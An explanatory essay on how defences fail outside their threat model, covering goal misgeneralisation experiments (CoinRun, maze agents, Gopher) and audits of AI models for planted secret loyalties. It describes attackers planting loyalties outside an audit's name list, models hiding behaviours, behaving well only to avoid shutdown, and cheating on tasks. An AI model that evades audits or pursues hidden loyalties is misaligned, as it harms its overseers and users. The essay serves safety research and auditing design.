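# Adversarial threat modelling and accidental goal misgeneralisation: how defences fail outside their assumed boundary

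## Threat models and their boundaries

In computer security, a threat model is a stated set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The designers of a defence claim that it works against an attacker who fits those assumptions. Nobody can build or test a defence against everything, so designers choose which threats to stop, whether or not anyone writes the choice down. A defence may pass every test against those threats and still fail, because the system meets a situation that nobody had thought of, or because an attacker who knows which threats the defence covers tries something else.

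### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out what a threat model for a machine learning system should contain. It covers adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a system err. Usually the attacker changes a picture so slightly that a person hardly notices, but an image classifier labels it wrongly. Researchers had proposed many defences, but others had quickly broken most of them, and Carlini and colleagues blamed much of this on poor testing.

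An attacker's goal may be to cause any mistake or a particular one. Someone who writes a malicious program wants a detector to pass it as harmless, and the defender may care little about the opposite error. The attacker's knowledge can range from everything about the system, including the model's internal parameters (a white-box attack), to only the answers it returns to queries (a black-box attack). Capabilities are what the attacker can do, and researchers often write the limit as a formula. If *x* is the original picture, *x′* the altered one and *D* a measure of the difference between them, the attacker may use any *x′* for which *D*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε, where ε is a small number. With one common choice of *D*, no single pixel may change by more than ε.

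A threat model fixes in advance which attacks count. Without one, Carlini and colleagues argue, a claim of robustness is either trivial or impossible to refute. A critic could refute the bare statement "this classifier is robust" by tampering with the classifier's stored parameters, or by swapping a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. But if the designer may respond to every attack by saying that it does not count, no experiment can contradict the statement.

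The limits in a threat model may not describe any real attacker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers used much the same rule, in which the attacker receives a random input and may alter it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. For example, someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture heavily, because the viewers know the stream is pirated and will tolerate the result. The usual measures of difference also match human perception poorly. Shifting a whole image by one pixel looks like a subtle change to a person, but for most images it is a large change by these measures.

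Carlini and colleagues accept that the small-change rule is a poor match for real threats, but defend it as worthwhile because a system that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against freer attackers too. That seems fair, but withstanding tiny changes doesn't show that a system would withstand freer attackers. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) still use the three-part scheme in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They sort attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and add the stage of the system's life at which the attack occurs.

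### The threat boundary

The threat boundary separates the failures and attacks that designers want a defence to stop from everything they left out. For example, a front door might have a lock rated under UL 437, a test standard for key locks. Lockwiki's *UL 437* lists test times for a door lock of ten minutes for picking and five minutes each for forcing, drilling, sawing and prying. Testers may use picks made for that make of cylinder, a drill turning at up to 1,900 revolutions a minute, and a slam-hammer with a head weighing up to three pounds. These conditions form a threat model in which the attacker wants to open the lock, knows what lock it is, and has certain tools and a set number of minutes.

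If a burglar breaks a window beside the door and climbs in, the lock has not failed, and its rating is still accurate. A second American standard, ANSI/BHMA (2014), has separate tests for destructive attack and surreptitious entry, but it covers high-security cylinders, not windows. "The lock works" means that the lock resists particular tools for a particular time. A householder who takes it to mean "the house is secure" is assuming something that no laboratory has checked. Even an attack on the lock itself falls outside the rating if the burglar has a heavier hammer or more time than the test allowed.

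Professional designers quite commonly "protect the wrong things", as Anderson and Needham remark in *Programming Satan's Computer*. They give the example of prepayment electricity meters, which customers top up with tokens bought at a shop. The designers of one such system protected the value on the token but not the tariff code. People could therefore make tokens that set the price at a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which kept a meter running almost for ever.

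Carlini and colleagues would not count an attack outside a defence's stated limits as a failure of that defence. If designers claim robustness against changes of total size 1.5 or less, where total size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, an attacker may still succeed under a different limit, such as 0.1 on any one pixel. That result is useful to the field, but it "is not a break of the defense", because the designers never claimed to stop such an attack. Gruss objects to this kind of answer in his lecture slides, *Every Threat Model is Wrong*. He works on attacks against computer hardware, including confidential virtual machines, which should protect a customer's software even from the machine that hosts it. He lists "not part of our threat model" among vendors' replies, and responds, "but the attack works, what now!?"

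The two positions can be reconciled because they address different concerns. Carlini and colleagues are judging a claim on its own terms, since nobody could ever establish a claim if critics could refute it by changing those terms. Gruss is concerned with the customer, who loses the data however carefully the vendor worded the claim. He proposes keeping two lists, one of the threats that designers aim to stop and another of the threats that they do not know how to handle. Customers would then at least have a written record of the gaps.

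### Kerckhoffs's principle

Where a defence's boundary lies matters more when the attacker can find out, and security work normally assumes the attacker can. Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the strict form for ciphers, which is that security must depend only on the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military cipher in 1883, one of which was that the enemy could steal the system without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later stated the assumption as "the enemy knows the system".

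The principle allows secrets. Petitcolas reads the requirements more generally as advice to keep few secrets and make them easy to replace, since any secret is a place where the system may break. An army can change a key far more easily than its cipher. Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning. They say testers should assume the attacker knows everything about the defence, and a designer may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. They also insist on testing against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and chooses or refines the attack in response to it. In their view, tests against less informed attackers have "very limited utility".

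Kerckhoffs was writing about mechanisms, but his assumption also applies to the threat boundary. Someone who knows how a defence works can usually tell what its designers built it to stop, and therefore what they left out. Lock standards, for example, are on sale to anyone. An attacker with that knowledge can pick a target, route or moment outside the boundary instead of defeating the defence. Adversarial scope expansion is a convenient name for this move.

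### Training and distribution shift

Systems also cross their boundaries without an attacker, and how this happens depends partly on how people build them. Vassilev and colleagues divide the life of a predictive model into two stages. In the training stage, developers give an algorithm a large set of examples, often with the right answers attached, and the algorithm adjusts the model to reduce a measure of its error. In reinforcement learning, another common method, the system acts in an environment and the algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward. Developers usually test the model before the deployment stage, when it meets new cases for which nobody has supplied the answer.

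The test normally uses examples that the developers set aside from the same collection. A good score therefore shows that the model handles situations like those in the collection, in roughly the same proportions. Distribution shift is a difference, in kind or frequency, between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Gilmer and colleagues warn that learned systems can fail in ways that follow no historical pattern of human or software failure, and that error on set-aside data will not necessarily reveal these failures. They cite an experiment by Rosenfeld in which moving an object in the background of a picture occasionally made a detector miss or mislabel other, unchanged objects.

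Such a failure is often just incompetence. But a system trained with correct feedback can also remain competent in the new situation while pursuing an unintended goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

An attacker can also cause a distribution shift, so the term does not distinguish attacks from accidents. The difference is whether the new situations depend on the defence. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who has to move first, without seeing the defender's model, produces inputs of a fixed kind, which the defender can collect and train on. When the attacker moves second and fits the inputs to the model, the defender has no fixed kind of input to collect.

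### Average-case and worst-case risk

Average-case risk applies when the probabilities of different situations do not depend on the defence. It is the expected harm, which is the sum of the harm in each situation weighted by that situation's probability. Worst-case risk applies when an attacker can choose the situation. It is the greatest harm to the defender in any situation the attacker can bring about, however unlikely that situation was to arise by itself.

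How serious a flaw is depends on whether a system's inputs are random or chosen by an attacker. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. Someone who tests it on a million random cases has just under a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing a failure, and so will almost certainly be unable to tell it from a system that never fails. If the cases in use are also random and each failure does little harm, the missed flaw matters little, though a system that made a billion decisions a day would still fail about once a day. But an attacker who can find the failing case and present it at will can make the system fail every time.

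The two risks also differ in how hard they are to measure. Carlini and colleagues note that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples often give a usable estimate of an average. An exact worst case usually can't be computed, so testers must search for bad cases without knowing whether they have found the worst one. Even a perfect search would cover only the situations available to the attacker under the threat model, so a worst-case guarantee doesn't extend to attacks outside it.

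### Accidents and attacks

Harm from outside the boundary can thus happen by accident or because someone deliberately exploits the gap. The damage can look identical, as with a stop sign. Much research on self-driving cars has concerned subtle tampering with road signs, but Gilmer and colleagues observe that a sign may also blow over in the wind, or someone may knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and defeats the classifier completely. In either case the car approaches a junction with no visible sign, and a defence against subtle tampering does not help.

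The difference between accidental and deliberate failure shows only over time. Road authorities can count how many signs blow down in a year, and if they strengthen the posts at windy junctions, the wind will not move on to the others. A person taking down signs may well move on, and may also wait for the junction and the hour at which a missing sign does the most damage. In his foreword to Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, Schneier describes the first kind of engineering as programming Murphy's computer, which has to work despite random errors and mistakes. He calls the second kind programming Satan's computer, where an intelligent adversary repeatedly tries to make things fail in the worst way at the worst time. He took that phrase from Anderson and Needham.

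Gruss grants that a model more pessimistic than reality is good enough, but only when there is no adversary. A sea wall built for a higher tide than the coast has ever seen also stops every lower tide, so its builder can ignore the details of particular tides. An adversary, however, can "just step outside the threat model" and attack differently. Defending against adversaries can even make accidental failures more likely. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a classifier that resists imperceptible tampering better but reads ordinary, unaltered signs worse. Researchers have also tended to study the two problems separately. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, exclude failures that need no adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, from their taxonomy.

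There are still reasons to hope that work on either adversarial or accidental failures will help with the other. Anderson and Needham hoped that lessons from "Satan's computer", where an adversary causes the failures, would help with "Murphy's computer", where they happen by accident. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary tries to make a system misbehave and cannot, this is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't either. However, their adversary searches only within stated limits. Even if every permitted alteration to a sign in a test area has failed to cause an error, a gale can still flatten the sign. A long record without accidents is also weak evidence of safety against an attacker who has studied that record and is looking for what it leaves out. It is unclear whether any one kind of evidence can cover both accidental failures and those an attacker chooses.

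## Accidental goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation can look like sabotage because the system stays competent while it pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) showed how it can arise even when the feedback is entirely correct.

### Two settings with the same score

During training, a learning algorithm adjusts a system's internal numbers, called parameters, to score well on the training data. Two settings of the parameters may score equally well in training and still respond differently to situations that come up later. Because the score doesn't distinguish between them, which one the algorithm finds depends partly on chance, since it starts from random numbers, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a particular kind of model and algorithm to arrive at some solutions more easily than others.

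So far this describes any failure to generalise. Shah and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation only if two more conditions hold in the new situation. The system must still have the abilities that the intended task needs, which they judge by whether a little tuning would get it to do the task well. It must also fail at the intended task while behaving in a way that an observer could describe as doing some other task well. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

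The simplest example involves no neural network. An assistant that books Alice's flights infers weights for price, number of stops and flying at night from her past choices, then books the flight with the highest weighted total. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. In one training example, she took a non-stop night flight priced at 7 and turned down a night flight at 4 and a daytime flight at 8, each with one stop. Her weights give these flights totals of −10, −12 and −13, so the non-stop flight scores highest. But weights of 1, −5 and 2 give totals of 9, 1 and 3, and the same flight still scores highest.

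The other training example does not distinguish between the two sets of weights either, because Alice again took the only non-stop flight. An assistant that learned the wrong set would get every training answer right and then book as though Alice liked expensive night flights. Given a non-stop day flight priced at 4 and a non-stop night flight priced at 8, it would book the night flight. Alice's examples were correct, but she never had to choose between two non-stop flights.

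### Lost abilities and faulty objectives

The same agent can lose its abilities in one test, but keep and misuse them in another. Shah and colleagues examined an agent that another team had trained in a simulated 3D world full of obstacles. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. During training, a scripted bot often visited the spheres in the right order alongside the agent, and the agent learned to follow it.

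With its view turned upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When its partner was replaced with an "anti-expert", a bot that always headed for a wrong sphere, the agent steered round the obstacles as well as ever but followed the bot from one penalty to the next. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. A capability failure would usually have left it with a reward of about zero. Its inputs included its own recent rewards, so it had the information to detect the mistake.

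Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this distinction into a calculation. They compare how probable a path is if it comes from an agent pursuing a goal with how probable it is if it comes from a "device" that follows a rule without aiming at anything. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a system was an agent when it travelled to the goal's former location. The probability was 0.067 for a system that had memorised one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

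Goal misgeneralisation differs from specification gaming, in which the designers specify the wrong objective and the system does well on it in a way they did not intend. Langosco and colleagues note that a system with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on its training objective in a new situation, while a system that games its objective scores highly. A designer who can still compute the reward can therefore tell the two apart.

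A designer may not know exactly what the training rewarded. InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when asked how to shoplift. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training included few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the human raters were instructed to put helpfulness above harmlessness and may have preferred such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on harmful questions were inconsistent. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is correct.

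### Coins, keys and monsters

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on computer-generated levels so that it could not succeed by memorising them, but the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies competently.

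The agent still picked up many coins because it ran into them on the way. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their own replication, their agent's score hardly changed.

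When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and more randomisation increased this further. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level later found coins anywhere.

Agents in other games relied on other features. Langosco and colleagues trained one to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, matching colour rather than shape. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and its training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, though half of them were useless.

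Sometimes a system's own success creates the situation in which it fails. In Monster Gridworld, a game that Shah and colleagues designed, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it without a shield. If a monster hits a shielded agent, both monster and shield disappear. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always around, and tested it on 200-step games. In the longer games, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless. This agent then shifted somewhat towards apples but still collected shields at their expense, even though shields had never earned it a point. An agent trained on 100-step games had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

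### The dispute over the term

Nate Soares objects to the term "misgeneralisation" in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*. He describes two imaginary AIs that both seem to make people happy in training. One pursues a concept of happiness that matches ours in ordinary cases, but once it is powerful, it satisfies that concept by locking people in cells and drugging them with opiates. The other never pursues happiness. It has a mixture of other goals, such as getting energy and memory, that happen to produce kind behaviour together until circumstances change.

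Soares thinks the word "misgeneralisation" is misleading for both problems, especially for the AI with mixed goals. He compares that AI to primates, which evolution selected for passing on their genes. The primates that became clever enough to invent condoms had never had a concept of genetic fitness to misapply. He also worries that people who lump these problems together will dismiss them as a lack of skill that smarter AIs will outgrow. He argues that a capable AI will probably understand what people mean by happiness, and that the hard part is making it care about happiness in that sense.

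Several commenters defended the term. One considered "generalisation" neutral because a system receives rewards in some situations and acts in others, and whatever it does there is how it generalised. To this commenter, "mis" means only that the programmer intended something else. Another objected that the word still suggests that a natural, correct generalisation exists, and offered "malgeneralisation", but conceded that this might sound like malice. A commenter who quoted the definition by Langosco and colleagues as "our definition" would apply the term only to the AI with mixed goals, because the opiate AI does well on its training objective, so its designers specified the wrong thing. The same commenter admitted that the definition is flawed because it applies a reward function to situations outside those used in training.

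Another defender argued that what misgeneralises is a "behavioural goal", a goal that an observer can ascribe to a system to model what it does. This seems a good answer to the complaint about wording, and it is close to how Shah and colleagues use the term. But Soares's point still partly holds, because an ascribed goal may stop fitting in the next new situation. In CoinRun, "get to the end wall" described the agent's behaviour as well as "move right" did, until Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It kept moving right all 114 times it got there. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so two parts of the same system had learned different substitutes for the coin.

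### How much variety training needs

The 2 per cent that helped so much in CoinRun will not be enough in every environment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions may fail to correct an agent. A level is distinguishing if an agent can lose reward there by pursuing the wrong goal, and α is the share of such levels in training. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that training may stop once the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop with this agent. If a share β of the levels in deployment are distinguishing, and the agent loses more than *C* on each of them, its average loss there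 is more than β*C*.

Their remedy is to train the agent to minimise regret, which is the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. A second program, the adversary, keeps selecting levels on which the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If an agent always runs to the corner of a maze, the adversary will tend to select mazes with the cheese somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if this training brings the agent within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, its average score in use will also be within ε of the best possible. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level and that the levels in use come from the set available to the adversary. The adversary searches for accidents only within that set, which the designers define.

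The experiments used three maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training on random levels, agents in two of the games learned the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels were distinguishing. In the third game, about 1 per cent was enough. Training against an adversary usually worked better, and the strongest version avoided the wrong goal in all three games at every nonzero share tested.

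In that version, the researchers computed the best possible score on each level exactly, which is rarely possible in practice. When the same adversary had to estimate that score in a game with keys and chests, it chose poor levels, and agents did worse than under ordinary training. If there were no distinguishing levels to start from, an adversary could help only if it could create some by editing other levels. The designers must also be able to supply the correct reward on the unusual levels that the adversary finds, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that a stated objective may be wrong in such cases.

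### Predicting the wrong goal

Designers could choose their variety better if they knew which wrong goal to expect. Shah and colleagues' definition establishes only that an unintended goal is possible. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict from agents' training which goals they would pursue. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 trained on one object and then another. They then put each of the 108 agents in 276 test environments, one for every pair of 24 objects, and counted how often it reached each object first over 100 runs. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on.

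Training did not require agents to choose consistently between objects, but they largely did. Brown and Young scored every object for each agent using three-quarters of that agent's choices, then used the scores to predict the rest. They tested a larger set of about 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze. Excluding near-ties, the scores identified the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs. A tester who has watched an agent make some choices can therefore predict most of the others. The scores come from the agent's behaviour after training, so this figure does not measure how well training history predicts choices.

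The agents' choices reflected that history. Shape usually influenced them more than colour. Crosses were the most influential feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least. Agents continued to favour features of their first object after training on a second. If the two objects shared a feature, agents came to favour it more strongly and learned less about whatever was new in the second object.

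To predict choices from training alone, Brown and Young built a model with ten adjustable numbers for each agent, as many as there are colours and shapes. In the model, training on an object raises its value to a fixed level and changes the value of other objects according to their similarity to it. Let φ list the features of the training object and φ′ those of another object, and let *K* be a table of similarities between features. For an agent that starts with no preferences, the other object's value as a share of the training object's is

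(φ′ · *K*φ) / (φ · *K*φ).

With Brown and Young's similarity estimates, training on a red cross gives a blue cross about 63 per cent of the red cross's value, and a red ring about 25 per cent. The model therefore predicts that the agent will usually prefer the blue cross to the red ring.

The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of pairs when Brown and Young counted reaching neither object as a possible outcome, and in 79.03 per cent when they left that outcome out. Fitting the model to the same data inflates these figures, but it did almost as well on training histories that were not used to fit it. Its average error, a measure of the gap between predicted and observed probabilities, was 0.153 on those histories and 0.151 on the data used to fit it. Treating every outcome as equally likely gave an error of 0.368.

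On unseen histories, a version of the model that included only the last training stage had an error of 0.207, so earlier training matters. A version that included both stages but ignored their order had an error of 0.155, nearly as low as the full model's. Brown and Young used only one type of neural network, one training algorithm and one run for each history. Other researchers had found that this type of network tends to favour shape over colour, so a different type might make different errors.

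### Language models

Language models can learn an unintended goal from only a few examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns in an expression and then evaluates it. Gopher could handle expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it generated the question "What's 6?" before answering. Every example contained a question, so they were all consistent with the goal "ask at least one question, then answer".

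Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which *Nature* published in January 2026, that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it broadly misaligned, meaning it acts against its developers' intentions in many other areas. Taylor and colleagues (2025) reported something similar in models that had learned to cheat on harmless tasks. Brown and Young cite both findings as examples of what can go wrong when training has several stages, and say that researchers still cannot predict how such behaviour arises. Their own model of maze agents has not solved this problem.

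Emergent misalignment does not fit neatly under Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires the feedback to be correct. If fine-tuning rewards cheating, the feedback is incorrect, and the puzzle is why the bad behaviour spreads so far. But emergent misalignment resembles goal misgeneralisation in that training on one kind of task changes how the system acts on others.

### Sampling accidental errors

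Accidental errors do not depend on anyone's knowledge of the defence. The agent's parameters stay fixed after training, and in ordinary use nobody moves the coin to make the agent fail. Testers can therefore get a usable estimate of the error rate from a random sample, provided that situations in use arise in the same way as those in the sample. The maze results also give them some idea of where to look, since errors there followed prominent features and earlier training. This reasoning would not cover a system that behaves well only because it expects its developers to shut it down otherwise, a possibility that Shah and colleagues also discuss.

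Sampling works only if the tests include situations where the intended and learned goals lead to different behaviour. Ten million more CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right would not have shown which goal the agent had learned, because both goals lead to the same place. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world never change during training. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurants during it, although the user would now prefer video calls. To catch this in advance, its developers would have had to think of testing it in a pandemic.

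Most of the evidence comes from small games, and the experimenters knew which features had stayed fixed in training when they decided what to change. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens. They would like researchers to measure how many of the features that stay fixed in training lead to a wrong goal when they change.

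Some cases are less artificial. Nobody designed the agent that followed the anti-expert to fail that way, and Shah and colleagues think some errors in medical imaging are also goal misgeneralisation. One skin-lesion classifier was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Another program, for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, was more likely to predict the disease when the image came from a hospital with sicker patients. Once developers suspect that the ruler affects the classifier, they can compare photographs with and without one to measure how often it causes an error. That error rate should hold until doctors change how they take photographs, and they are unlikely to do so to fool the classifier.

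## Attackers who choose a target outside the boundary

In adversarial scope expansion, an attacker finds out what the testers checked and attacks something they didn't check. Attackers have good reason to do this, whereas accidental errors tend to stay where testers found them.

### When an attacker can make the move

An attacker can reliably choose a target outside a defence's assumed boundary if they know or can infer the boundary, have a goal that an attack outside it would serve, have the resources to carry out that attack, and can try again after a failure.

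Attackers can often learn easily where a defence's boundary lies. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 language models that researchers can use to compare auditing methods. Each model was deliberately given one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and does not confess to it when asked. Auditors need shared tests like these, but anyone who reads the paper learns what kinds of behaviour auditors practise finding. An attacker may also be able to work out an unpublished boundary. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack in 2028 in which foreign operatives learn what sort of training data a company's filters let through, and the company takes about nine months to discover that its coding system is compromised.

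Whether an attacker can reach his goal outside the boundary depends on what that goal is. A burglar who wants jewellery doesn't care how he gets in, but a locksmith who wants to show that a rival's lock is worthless has to open that lock.

Attackers also differ in their money and access. Banerjee and Aarne list states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents as the main groups that might tamper with an advanced AI system. A state can fund an attack that a lone employee could not afford, but the employee may already have access that the state would have to buy or steal.

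An attacker with only one attempt can still go outside the boundary, but has to guess correctly where it lies. Repeated attempts make up for poor guesses. Ten independent attempts, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, give about an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. Private rehearsals also count as attempts, and failing in private harms the attacker less than failing in public.

### The attacker's choice

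Suppose an attacker is comparing several options. For each option *i*, let *p*(*i* | *d*) be the chance of success given the defence *d*, let *v*(*i*) be the value of success to the attacker, and let *c*(*i*) be the cost of trying. The attacker picks the option with the highest

*p*(*i* | *d*) × *v*(*i*) − *c*(*i*).

Doing nothing is also an option, and it is worth zero.

Suppose a burglar values the contents of a house at 100 (all the numbers here are invented). Picking the lock works 60 per cent of the time, and the burglar deducts 10 for effort and risk, so it is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. Breaking the window works 50 per cent of the time, and the burglar deducts 25 because of the noise, so it is worth 25. The burglar picks the lock. If the householder fits a better lock that can be picked only 20 per cent of the time, picking it is worth 10 and the burglar breaks the window instead.

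The new lock has helped somewhat, because it has cut the burglar's expected gain from 50 to 25. But the window became the better choice once the chance of picking the lock fell below 35 per cent, so whatever the householder spent on reducing that chance from 35 to 20 per cent had no effect on this burglar. She may even be worse off. If a burglary through the door costs her 100 and one through the window costs 130, because she must also replace the glass, her expected loss has risen from 60 to 65. To keep this burglar away, she would have to make his expected gain from every option negative, which for the window means a chance of success under 25 per cent.

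Real attackers may switch targets more slowly than the formula implies, out of habit or ignorance. The formula is still close to the standard mathematical model of the problem, the security game. In this model, a defender with limited resources decides how often to cover each of several targets, and an attacker observes those frequencies and picks the best target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems built on this model. One scheduled road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and the other assigned armed marshals to American flights.

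In a security game, if the defender covers a target with probability *q*, the attacker's expected result is *q* times the result when the target is covered plus (1 − *q*) times the result when it is not. When cover always stops the attack, this reduces to the formula above with *p* = 1 − *q*. One side's gain need not equal the other's loss. For example, an attacker may value the publicity from an attack, while the defender cares mainly about the damage.

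The model also has a boundary, because its attacker can choose only targets that the modeller has listed. The calculation omits any other target, so a defender who solves the game perfectly may still leave that target undefended.

### An audit with a list of names

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, called its principal. A system that helps officials choose suppliers might favour one company in its advice without telling anyone. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines the term to include only loyalties that somebody has intentionally caused. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, requires only that the system serve a specific actor's interests without disclosure. The broader definition is more useful to an auditor,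 who will often find a loyalty before knowing how it got there.

Because a loyalty has a particular beneficiary, auditors can look for it one name at a time. The position paper calls this a "tractable defensive foothold". Auditors would list likely principals, such as heads of government and executives of AI companies. For each name, they would compare the system's behaviour when that person's interests were at stake with its behaviour in matching situations that involved someone else. A system that recognised the test might behave well only during it, which is a problem for most tests of behaviour.

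Suppose the list has 50 names (all numbers in this example are invented). Accidental loyalties fall on listed names 90 per cent of the time, since they tend to form around people who are prominent in the training data. The audit catches 80 per cent of the loyalties to listed names, or 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of all accidental loyalties. A developer who measured it on accidental cases would conclude that it worked fairly well.

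Now suppose that an attacker who knows the list plants a loyalty to a principal who is not on it. The audit misses it. The audit would still catch four out of five loyalties to listed names, but the figure of 72 per cent also depended on how often loyalties fell on those names, and the attacker has reduced that frequency to zero.

Even the 80 per cent may be too high. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that fixed sets of test prompts revealed nothing unless the auditors knew the principal, and little even then. Checking the training data worked better.

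A name may also be missing because of who wrote the list. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that US agencies have good reason to check whether an AI system favours its developer or a foreign power, but that officials in the executive branch have no such reason to look for a hidden objective that favours themselves. An attacker among those officials wouldn't have to search for a gap in the list, because the auditors' own interests would already have led them to leave the officials out.

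### Drawing the names at random

The auditors could instead compile 500 candidates, including the original 50, and secretly draw 50 of them at random for each audit. Each candidate then has a one in ten chance of being tested. If an audit still catches 80 per cent of loyalties to the candidates it tests, it has a 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 per cent chance of catching the attacker's loyalty, whichever of the 500 the attacker chooses.

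No other way of choosing 50 names can guarantee more than eight per cent. The 500 chances of selection always add up to 50, so if some names have a better than one in ten chance, others must have a worse one, and an attacker who knows the odds will choose among those. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) describes the same general situation, in which the defender has several inspections to allocate and each can cover at most one target.

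Only the result of the draw has to stay secret. The auditors could publish all 500 names and the odds. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) explains that an attacker who watches guards long enough can learn how often they visit a place, but not whether they will be there at a particular hour. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the result is like a key, a small secret that the auditors replace for every audit. They could also draw the names after the developers have finished changing the system, so that even an insider who saw the result could not move the loyalty to a safer name.

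Publishing the odds need not hurt the auditors if they choose the odds well. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that a defender who commits to a strategy in advance can always commit to the one she would have used anyway, so in their model being able to commit never leaves her worse off. They also prove that in many security games, the best strategy against an attacker who has watched the defender is also a good reply to one who has not. This result applies to cases like the draw, where each inspection covers a single target, but it can fail when the attacker can strike several targets at once.

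However, the random draw also catches only 8 per cent of accidental loyalties, if all of them fall somewhere among the 500. The auditors could keep the old list and add 50 names drawn from the other 450, which would roughly double the work.

| Names tested in each audit (invented numbers) | Accidental loyalties caught | Planted loyalties caught, if the attacker knows the method |
|---|---:|---:|
| The fixed list of 50 | 72% | 0% |
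| 50 drawn from 500 | 8% | 8% |
| The fixed list, plus 50 drawn from the other 450 | about 73% | about 9% |

The last row assumes that the attacker avoids the fixed list but stays among the 500. All three audits still miss an attacker who goes outside the 500.

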